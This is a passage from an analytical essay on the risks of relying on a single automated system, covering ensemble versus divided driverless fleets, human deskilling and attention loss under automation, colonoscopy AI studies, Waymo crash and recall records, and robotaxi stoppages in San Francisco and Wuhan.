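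They give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm loses the wisdom of crowds and explores fewer new options. They propose combining the different algorithms into one "ensemble" that everybody uses. This can perform at least as well as the separate algorithms, though they are unsure whether it is practical. A vote among programs inside every car would be such an ensemble.

### One ensemble or several fleets

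Suppose a million cars meet the same hard input on the same day, and each independently written program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on it. The last column measures harm as the square of the number of failures.

| Arrangement | Average number of cars that fail | Chance that every car fails | Average harm, in billions of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program in every car | 100,000 | 10% | 100 |
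| Two programs, each in half the cars | 100,000 | 1% | 55 |
| Five programs, each in a fifth of the cars | 100,000 | 0.001% | 28 |
| The same three-program vote in every car | 28,000 | 2.8% | 28 |

Dividing the fleet doesn't change the average number of failures but makes total failure much rarer. The ensemble prevents most failures and, by this measure of harm, does as well as dividing the fleet among five programs, so Hedden and Raghavan's answer holds up fairly well here. But the ensemble leaves a 2.8 per cent chance that the whole fleet fails. Someone who worries mainly about that outcome would choose five programs, or even two, over the ensemble.

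An ensemble also needs a rule for disagreements. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any difference between them turned the lights red. In the Airbus A310, a large enough difference between two programs disconnected the automatic control of the flaps and slats, and the crew could still land safely using backup procedures. Driverless cars could likewise stop whenever their programs disagree, but in a snowstorm this might happen in thousands of cars at once, and the stopped cars would block the roads.

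When a lock uses two alcohol detectors to stop drunk drivers from starting a car, the rule for combining their results determines which kind of error becomes more common. Suppose each detector wrongly detects alcohol in one sober driver in 1,000 and misses one drunk driver in ten, and their errors are independent. If the car refuses to start only when both detect alcohol, it blocks one sober driver in a million but misses 19 per cent of drunk drivers. If either detector can block the car, it misses only 1 per cent of drunk drivers but blocks about two sober drivers in 1,000. Correlated errors reduce the benefit of combining detectors. If half the sober drivers who fail one detector also fail the other, requiring both to agree still blocks one sober driver in 2,000.

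Hard inputs, bad updates and broken servers can all cause shared failures. Different systems are more clearly separate when the cause is an update or a server, since one company's faulty update doesn't reach another company's cars. An ensemble doesn't protect against a faulty update if all its programs arrive in that update. Companies also lose some of this separation if they buy maps or network service from the same supplier.

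Dividing the market between two programs adds ordinary crashes if the second program is less safe than the first. In the earlier invented example, a shared program halves the 37,248 fatal crashes a year but causes 10,000 in a single day once a decade. Suppose instead that two companies each supply half the cars, and each program fails once a decade, on different days. If harm grows in proportion to the number of cars that fail at once, each failure causes 5,000 fatal crashes, and the division prevents none. If harm grows with the square of that number, each failure causes 2,500, and the division prevents an average of 500 fatal crashes a year. Half the cars would have about 9,300 ordinary fatal crashes a year with the better program, so the extra crashes outnumber the 500 prevented if the second program's ordinary crash rate is more than about 5 per cent higher.

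## What dependence does to the people who must take over

Splitting a fleet between two programs limits how many cars fail together, but the people in those cars still have to take over. Suppose a million cars lose their driving software at once. If 99 per cent of the people inside manage to steer, 10,000 cars go out of control. If 95 per cent do, 50,000 cars go out of control, which is 25 times as bad by the squared measure of harm used earlier. A drop from 99 to 95 per cent would be hard to notice while cars fail one at a time.

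Dependence could cause such a loss in several ways. People's attention may wander while the machine works, their skill may fade without practice, and they may take more risks because they feel protected. The worries about attention and skill go back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate whatever they can and leave people the remaining tasks, including rescuing the process when the automation fails. That usually happens when something unusual has gone wrong, so the person taking over needs more skill than average but has had less practice.

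### Attention

Even a highly motivated person can keep watching a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Bainbridge took this finding from laboratory experiments published in 1950 and concluded that people can't do the basic job of watching for rare faults. An alarm can do it for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Staging extra failures to keep operators alert would teach them to distrust the machine.

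People who aren't controlling a process also lose track of what it is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the state of the process, whereas a driver who has to take over from software gets a few seconds. The automation can also hide a growing fault by correcting for it, as when a car steers against a slowly deflating tyre until it can no longer compensate.

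*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to resume control. They were slower when they had a phone in their hand or were looking at something other than the road. Some drivers take much longer. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 people in a simulator, who were asked to take back control at 70 miles an hour when there was no emergency. The typical driver took between four and five seconds, or about six while reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels about 800 metres.

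In a mass failure, the slowest drivers matter more than the average driver. If one driver in a hundred needs 20 seconds to take over and only ten are available, about 10,000 drivers in a million simultaneous takeovers would be too late. Participants in an experiment also probably expect something to happen, and they usually get a signal to take over, which drivers don't get when the software fails to detect its own failure.

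People seem to pay less attention as they get used to an automated system. For *Disengagement from Driving when Using Automation during a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues lent cars to 20 drivers. After a month with a system that controlled both steering and speed, drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample is small, but the result is what we would expect if people learn from experience that they rarely need to intervene.

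### Skill

An experienced plant operator can settle a process with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes it swing above and below its target. Bainbridge argued that operators who only monitor will gradually return towards a beginner's level, because physical skills and the ability to recall knowledge quickly both deteriorate without use.

Evidence from pilots gives some support for this. Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental work that the computers normally did, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. If the same is true of cars, former drivers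 might still be able to steer but have more trouble judging what other traffic is about to do.

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious growths on the screen. Afterwards the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

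The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. At those rates, doctors examining 1,000 patients would find adenomas in about 60 fewer people than before. The statistical margin around the drop is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

The researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or not, so other changes over those months could explain the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 after it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know the reason for the examination for more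 than a third of patients. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, and doctors with that many more patients may have hurried.

Another reason for caution is that the examinations done with AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the 28.4 per cent that doctors had managed before they had AI (although that difference could be chance). In an earlier randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4 per cent to about 34. So something seems to have lowered detection both with and without AI. It might have been the patients or the workload, or the doctors might have come to search less carefully, with the AI only partly making up for it.

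Even if AI caused the whole fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. Budzyń and colleagues answer the objection that skills drift over time anyway by saying that such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months. That seems right, but it also makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to spot an adenoma. Romańczyk suggested to Fortune (2025) that they relied too much on the AI, and the paper describes doctors becoming less motivated and less focused without it. This would be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill, and people can presumably recover from it faster.

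A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), fits that reading. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
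|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times the original odds, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding Polish figure, 0.69, is below that range. But the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once the AI is gone. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to depend on the AI, since their detection rate didn't rise when they had it. Three of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase, too few to reveal much about them individually.

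A three-year study by Taishi Okumura and colleagues is also fairly reassuring. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies, some with AI and some without. In the examinations without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a small loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one.

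People who depend on automation might lose judgement as well as technique. Verfassungsblog's *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (2026) argues for guns that refuse to fire at plainly illegal targets, and mentions a concern about "moral deskilling", in which automation weakens people's ability to make ethical decisions. It responds with precedents such as automatic emergency braking, but gives no data for either the concern or the response.

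### Risk

The classic test of whether people offset added protection by taking more risks involved a Munich taxi company. In the 1980s, the company fitted some of its cars with anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so that the driver can still steer while braking hard. The rest of the cars were identical except for the brakes. Aschenbrenner and Biehl compared the two groups over three years, during which they had 747 accidents in total. The taxis with anti-lock brakes had no fewer accidents than those without.

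Observers posing as passengers rated 113 trips without knowing which brakes each car had. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less precisely and got into more conflicts with other traffic. The following year, the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with especially bad records. Accidents then fell in both groups, so the drivers could evidently drive more safely when they had a reason to.

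The study is strong evidence that these drivers changed how they drove, but taxi drivers are paid to get through traffic quickly and may gain more than most people do from cornering harder. In the wider population, riskier driving seems to offset less of the brakes' benefit. In *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009), a study for the American road safety regulator, Kahane and Dang found that anti-lock brakes made almost no net difference to fatal crashes but reduced non-fatal crashes by about 6 per cent in cars.

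Automatic emergency braking has done much better than anti-lock brakes. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, through which carmakers and the regulator share data, reported in 2025 that automatic braking cut crashes into the vehicle in front by about half, and by slightly more in newer models. Because these figures come from crashes on real roads, they already include the effect of any extra risks drivers took. One likely reason for the difference is that drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working and learn what the brakes let them do, while most people rarely or never trigger automatic emergency braking and so have little chance to adapt to it.

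If people take more risks because they have a safety device, this matters when the device fails, even if the extra risk cancels only part of the device's benefit. Suppose a town has 100 crashes a day. It adopts a device that prevents half of the crashes that would otherwise happen, and people respond by driving in a way that would cause 20 per cent more. While the device works, the town has 60 crashes a day. If every device fails and nobody knows, it has 120 a day, more than before the device existed.

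### When everyone is out of practice

A doctor who has become worse at finding adenomas can ask a colleague to take over a difficult case. But if every hospital bought the same AI within the same two or three years, the colleague may be out of practice too. Bainbridge noticed this problem on a smaller scale, within a single plant. An operator who only monitors may be told to call the supervisor when something goes wrong, but the supervisor can't take over either without recent practice.

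She also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators could not be expected to have those skills. This loss is slow and predictable. If a working life lasts 40 years and an occupation stops teaching the manual task today, about a quarter of its workers will never have done it after ten years, and half after twenty. Meanwhile, the automated system could improve every year, so its failure record would not show the loss.

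Can a population go back once it has lost a skill? Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, have a mathematical model of this for financial markets. It is a model of investors and prices, not of safety devices. Investors estimate what a share is worth, either with AI or with their own judgement. The AI systems make partly the same errors, while people's errors are independent. Relying on AI makes an investor's own judgement less precise:

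σ²(t + 1) = σ²(t)(1 + κd)

Here σ² is the variance of the person's errors, d is the weight they put on AI, from 0 to 1, and κ is how fast their skill fades. When κ is 0.02, as in the paper's simulations, the variance doubles after 35 periods if the person relies entirely on AI, or after about 70 if they give AI half the weight in each judgement.

Fund managers in the model also risk their jobs if they depart from what everyone else does and lose money. As this pressure grows, the market remains a mix of AI and human judgement until the pressure reaches a threshold, when nearly everyone switches to AI. Easing the pressure back below that threshold would restore the mix if skill never faded. But fading skill makes human judgement a worse option, so the pressure has to fall further before anyone wants to return to it. The longer the market has relied on AI, the further the pressure has to fall.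 In a simulation with 500 institutional investors, the switch to AI took about 8 years and the return took more than 15.

Much of this result follows from the assumption about skill. In the equation above, an investor who gives up AI entirely (d = 0) stops losing precision but never regains any. A more detailed version lets practice restore precision slowly. Meng and Chen support the assumption with research on forgetting and on pilots. Their data on real investors measure how similar portfolios have become and how often companies mention AI, but not whether anyone's judgement has declined. They also point out that other losses would have the same effect, such as those caused by a firm reorganising itself around the AI.

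Brakes have nothing like the model's price effects, but the one-way tendency probably carries over. After a disastrous failure across its fleet of automated taxis, a city might want its human drivers back, but find that they have retired, the driving schools have closed and most people under thirty have never held a licence. It might then put the same fleet back on the road because it has no alternative, even if it would not have chosen that fleet at the outset.

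### Poor fallbacks and practice

One could reply that many of these fallbacks were poor to begin with. A drunk driver, for example, is a weak safeguard. Budzyń and colleagues cite a large trial in which around a quarter of doctors fell short of the recommended detection rate before AI was introduced. Bainbridge thought no human response could be relied on when a failure unfolds within a few seconds. Processes that can fail this quickly need a reliable automatic response, and engineers shouldn't build them if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

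Some loss of skill can also be worth accepting for the benefits of AI. The Polish paper cites a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain is real, and doctors lose 6 points when the AI is off, patients as a whole would still be better off unless the AI was unavailable for more than about 57 per cent of examinations. An outage lasting a week a year would affect far fewer than that. However, this conclusion depends on the 8.1-point gain, and the Polish centres didn't see a gain of that size.

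Where the fallback is worth keeping, Bainbridge proposed that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is not feasible. Good evidence shows that frequent drills preserve a skill that people seldom use. *Optimal Training Frequency for Acquisition and Retention of High-quality CPR Skills* (2019), a randomised trial by Anderson and colleagues, compared hospital staff who practised resuscitation every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly performed excellent resuscitation, compared with 26 per cent of those who practised every three months and 15 per cent of those who practised once a year. Annual refresher courses, which are common, may therefore do little to preserve the skill.

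The evidence for rotating between automatic and manual work is weaker. The Polish centres already rotated in a sense, with the AI off on some days, and detection on those days still fell. Okumura's doctors also worked both with and without AI, but showed no decline. Switching the AI off now and then may not be enough if people treat those days as a lesser version of the normal ones. Feedback might help, such as showing doctors their own detection rates for the days without AI. In Meng and Chen's simulated market, capping investors' reliance on AI at 70 per cent worked better than any other single rule and cut price swings by 26 per cent, but that result again depends on how skill is modelled.

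A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, as Bainbridge pointed out, so training has to teach general problem-solving as well as set responses. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job. But a company that has just bought a very reliable system is unlikely to want to spend more on preparing for its failure.

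For cars, practising on public roads could cause nearly as many deaths as the failure it guards against. In the earlier invented example, the shared program's one bad day a decade causes an average of 1,000 fatal crashes a year. If people kept in practice by driving 5 per cent of their miles by hand, at the old crash rate, that would bring back about 930 of the 18,600 fatal crashes the program prevents each year. The practice would have to prevent 93 per cent of the fatal crashes on the bad day to offset the ones it caused. Simulators avoid this danger, though few people would use one every month. It might be more realistic to keep a small group in full practice, such as ambulance, fire and bus drivers. They could keep essential services running while engineers repaired the program, though they couldn't rescue a million stranded cars.

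## Crash and recall records of driverless fleets

The earlier examples relied on guesses that a shared driving program would halve fatal crashes but cause a disaster once a decade. Waymo's cars have now driven far enough to replace part of the first guess with measurements, and the company's recalls show what happens when every car has the same flaw. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the driverless fleet at 4,488 vehicles, about 50% more than the 3,000 used earlier to estimate how long stranded cars would wait for help.

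### Injuries per mile

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It counts its cars' crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes in which | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
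|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone was seriously hurt or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Anyone was hurt | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A pedestrian was hurt | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

Most of these counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, so they may be off by one or two. The ranges account for random variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exactly known.

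The figures for human drivers come from police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure, because the regulator estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to police. That adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 per cent.

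The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones. Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher standard, but nobody has good data on how many miles they drive. If leaving out the worst drivers halved the expected number of serious crashes to 29, Waymo's three would still be about 90 per cent fewer.

Waymo's own researchers developed this method and published it in a peer-reviewed journal. Their latest reviewed comparison stops at 56.7 million miles, so the current figures apply a reviewed method to newer data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a study of the types of crash that driverless cars have, notes that an earlier comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes. The result has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, though a bias in the method would also persist.

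Insurance claims provide a partial check, because they don't depend on police reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than drivers in general. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with drivers of recent models with modern safety features, so the benefit doesn't come mainly from comparing new cars with old ones.

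Waymo was involved in all these comparisons except the study of crash types, which doesn't estimate rates. The regulator requires companies to report crashes and publishes the reports, so outsiders can check the crash counts, but the mileage comes from Waymo. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Some safety advocates still call the data incomplete, according to the transport journalist Hawkins.

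One program's good record is weak evidence about driverless cars in general. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared early driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed considerably more often. Each company had driven only about a million miles or less, and the comparison includes minor crashes. Still, a city that had split its taxis between the two companies to avoid depending on one system would probably have had more ordinary crashes than if it had used only Waymo.

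The total number of crashes can also mislead. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile fell.

Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Phantom braking could contribute to these crashes, but the published totals don't show how often the Waymo car was the one hit from behind.

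### Deaths and freeways

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to show whether they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same streets, but not yet enough to show whether they have fewer fatal ones. Waymo acknowledges this and counts deaths among serious-injury crashes instead of reporting them separately. RAND's test requires 275 million miles even for a fleet with no fatal crashes, and Waymo's total is just short of that.

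Waymo researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers in each crash with the company's driving program. The program avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for the kinds of fatal crashes that human drivers have, but simulating those crashes can't reveal fatal mistakes that only the program would make.

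The comparison leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and includes hardly any driving in snow. The freeway gap matters more at present, since two of the 2026 recalls were for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes.

### The recalls

A recall rarely takes a driverless car off the road. Waymo owns its fleet and can repair the software remotely. American law requires a formal recall even when the company has already fixed the defect, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*.

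| What the cars did | Incidents in the recall record | Vehicles | From first incident to repair of the whole fleet | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | At least 7 crashes, 2022–2024 | 1,212 | Two years or more | No later recall for this flaw |
| Drove past stopped school buses | 12 citations, September–November 2025 | 3,067 | 8 weeks | More violations |
| Drove into flood water | 1, April 2026 | 3,791 | Same-day limits on where cars could drive; no final repair when Waymo filed | More cars entered flooded streets |
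| Entered freeway construction zones | 13, April–May 2026 | 3,871 | 11 weeks | 11 incidents in closed lanes |
| Moved off against a police officer's signal | 1 crash, May 2026 | 4,488 | 6 months | Too early to tell |
| Entered closed freeway lanes | 11, October–November 2026 | 4,488 | No repair by late November; freeway trips stopped | – |

Waymo's recalls over school buses, floods and construction zones involved latent shared defects. In its filings, Waymo estimated that 100 per cent of the recalled vehicles had the defect, though most of them never encountered the situation that triggered it.

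The school-bus flaw in Waymo's cars came from a software update. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights so that children can cross. Waymo's cars also had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature had not caused cars to pass stopped school buses until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus. Austin's school district reported one that passed a bus while a pupil was still in the road.

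Waymo released the update widely only in mid-September, and the first known incident came on 22 September. A longer trial on a few cars might not have helped much, because the whole fleet received just 12 citations in about seven weeks. At that rate, a test group of 5 per cent of the cars would have taken about twelve weeks, on average, to receive one. Staged release works well against faults that appear within hours, but a flaw that depends on a rare situation can go undetected at every stage.

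The construction-zone incidents were much less scattered. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one car that drove past closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix on 11 April and five that did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Twelve of the 13 incidents fell on two days. With no change to the software on either day, several cars met the same kind of closure and made the same mistake, much as the F-22s did at the date line.

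A single incident prompted the flood recall. On 20 April 2026, during severe weather in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected the water, slowed down and drove in anyway. The water swept it away (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). When a human driver does this, the police learn little about what other drivers would do, but Waymo's engineers could assume that the other 3,790 cars would make the same mistake, and act before any of them did.

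The recall over hand signals also followed one incident. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car stopped at a junction on 8 May 2026 when an officer signalled it to, lost sight of the officer behind passing traffic, and moved forward into another vehicle. Waymo began updating the cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

### One update for every car

Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus correction in all 3,067 cars after its engineers had written it. No campaign could change the habits of that many human drivers in that time. Ordinary carmakers often have to wait for owners to bring their cars to a garage.

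Waymo can also keep the whole fleet out of a dangerous situation before anyone understands the cause. On the day of the San Antonio flood, it barred its cars from more places and weather conditions where they might meet deep water on faster roads. The day after the seven cars entered closed lanes in May, it restricted freeway driving. This ability may be a bigger advantage than the updates, because it doesn't depend on finding the right correction. But the restrictions lose the company business and leave passengers with longer trips or none.

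The school-bus case is a good test of how well the updates work. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Austin's school district recorded five more violations in November, after Waymo told it about software updates. Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it yet. But by late January 2026 the district had documented 23 violations, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the December recall.

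In November 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the repair had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The update therefore did not end the problem, though it may have reduced the rate of violations. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, whereas nearly a year has passed since the repair and the fleet has been driving more miles. The rate could have fallen by 80 per cent and most of the violations would still have come after the repair.

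One possible explanation is that the cars were passing stopped school buses for more than one reason. Atlanta's schools reported six cases dating back to May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). If the first was in May, it came three months before the software release that Waymo blames. Correcting that release across the fleet would then remove one cause but leave another in every car.

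Waymo says it has received no citations over school buses since March 2026, which suggests that later changes helped. But citations are an incomplete measure, since the first known incident, on 22 September 2025, didn't lead to one. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. In December 2025, the company said the corrected software was better than human drivers around school buses. That could be true even if violations continued, since human drivers pass stopped buses too.

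The freeway repair failed more clearly. Waymo updated every car between 16 and 29 June 2026 and began returning to freeways on 25 June. From 1 October to 9 November, its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that three cars entered one construction zone on 5 November and that another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic the next day. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. The state's regulator said the new incidents occurred despite the corrective actions after May, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

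In May, weeks after setting the limits that followed the San Antonio incident, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were again entering flooded streets. So three of the four flaws that Waymo had acted on by the end of June 2026 were followed by more incidents of the same general kind.

This weakens the case for fleet-wide repair but doesn't defeat it. An update can remove a known cause from every car within days. But driving into a closed lane is a symptom, and engineers may have to find several causes before it stops. Until then, every updated car still has the causes they missed. The inadequate repairs could still have made the cars safer, and Waymo had the means to pull the fleet off freeways when the problem continued.

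### What crash counts leave out

Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus flaw or the November incidents in closed lanes, so they do not appear in the table of injuries. The cars could have a 95 per cent lower rate of serious crashes and still do things that frighten road workers and parents. In June 2026, a CNN analysis found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as driving into oncoming traffic or passing within inches of pedestrians (Scripps News, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo called the incidents largely isolated. Although a list of alleged incidents can't show how often such manoeuvres happen, it can reveal a repeated mistake before anyone is injured.

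Crash records also capture few of the problems that stopped cars cause. Waymo counts a crash if another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but the crash rate stays the same if the car blocks a fire engine for ten minutes, even when a hundred others do the same. The mass stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan therefore barely appear in these records.

The totals also combine many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because each version alone would have too few miles for firm conclusions. The fleet was driving 2 million miles a week in late 2025, so a release used for eight weeks would cover 16 million miles. If it had no serious crashes, the 95 per cent upper bound on its serious-crash rate would be about 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human rate of 0.21. Engineers would probably replace the release before they had much evidence about it.

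A crash rate also doesn't measure how much harm a shared failure could do. Over 271 million miles, Waymo's cars had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had. A fault that made one in 80 of its 4,488 cars crash seriously on the same day would cancel that benefit. In early 2026, the fleet was preventing serious crashes at a rate of about 40 a year, so it could have such a day every two years and still do less harm than human drivers, at least if harm grows only in proportion to the number of crashes. The frequency of such days has to be estimated from how long the fleet has operated rather than how many miles it has driven, and it has operated for only a few years.

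## Two cities where driverless taxis stopped together

Crash records rarely include cars that stop and block a street, so the best evidence about mass stoppages comes from two nights. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo's cars waiting at junctions across the city. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the Chinese internet company Baidu's service, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. The power cut began outside Waymo's system, but police in Wuhan blamed the stoppage there on a malfunction in Baidu's own system.

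### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, and the cars usually did so. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days later, reports more than 7,000 such crossings on the day of the outage.

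Sometimes, though, a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, then waited for the answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that assistants send the car advice, after which it typically proceeds. They don't steer it. But with signals dark across whole districts, many cars sent requests at the same time. The assistants fell behind, as the queue model predicts, and some cars waited in the road.

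Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. They were a flaw shared across the fleet that could not have shown up while the fleet was small.

In January, Waymo (2026) described the day to the California Public Utilities Commission. The city replied in February with *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), written with the police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines the two documents.

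| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Noon | Waymo detects the first dark signals |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power; city dispatchers start calling its hotline |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
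| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service, except where the power is still off |

Waymo describes the first few hours as free of notable problems, but the firefighters and dispatchers had run into some by three o'clock. Reports peaked after the suspension. A company can stop taking bookings immediately, but each car must still reach a parking place or a depot, often through more junctions without working traffic lights. The fire had also cut power to some of the facilities that supported the cars.

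### How many cars and for how long

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. At most 829 cars could have stalled, and if all of them did, they stalled about twice each on average.

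Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made roughly one long stop for every four or five signals they crossed.

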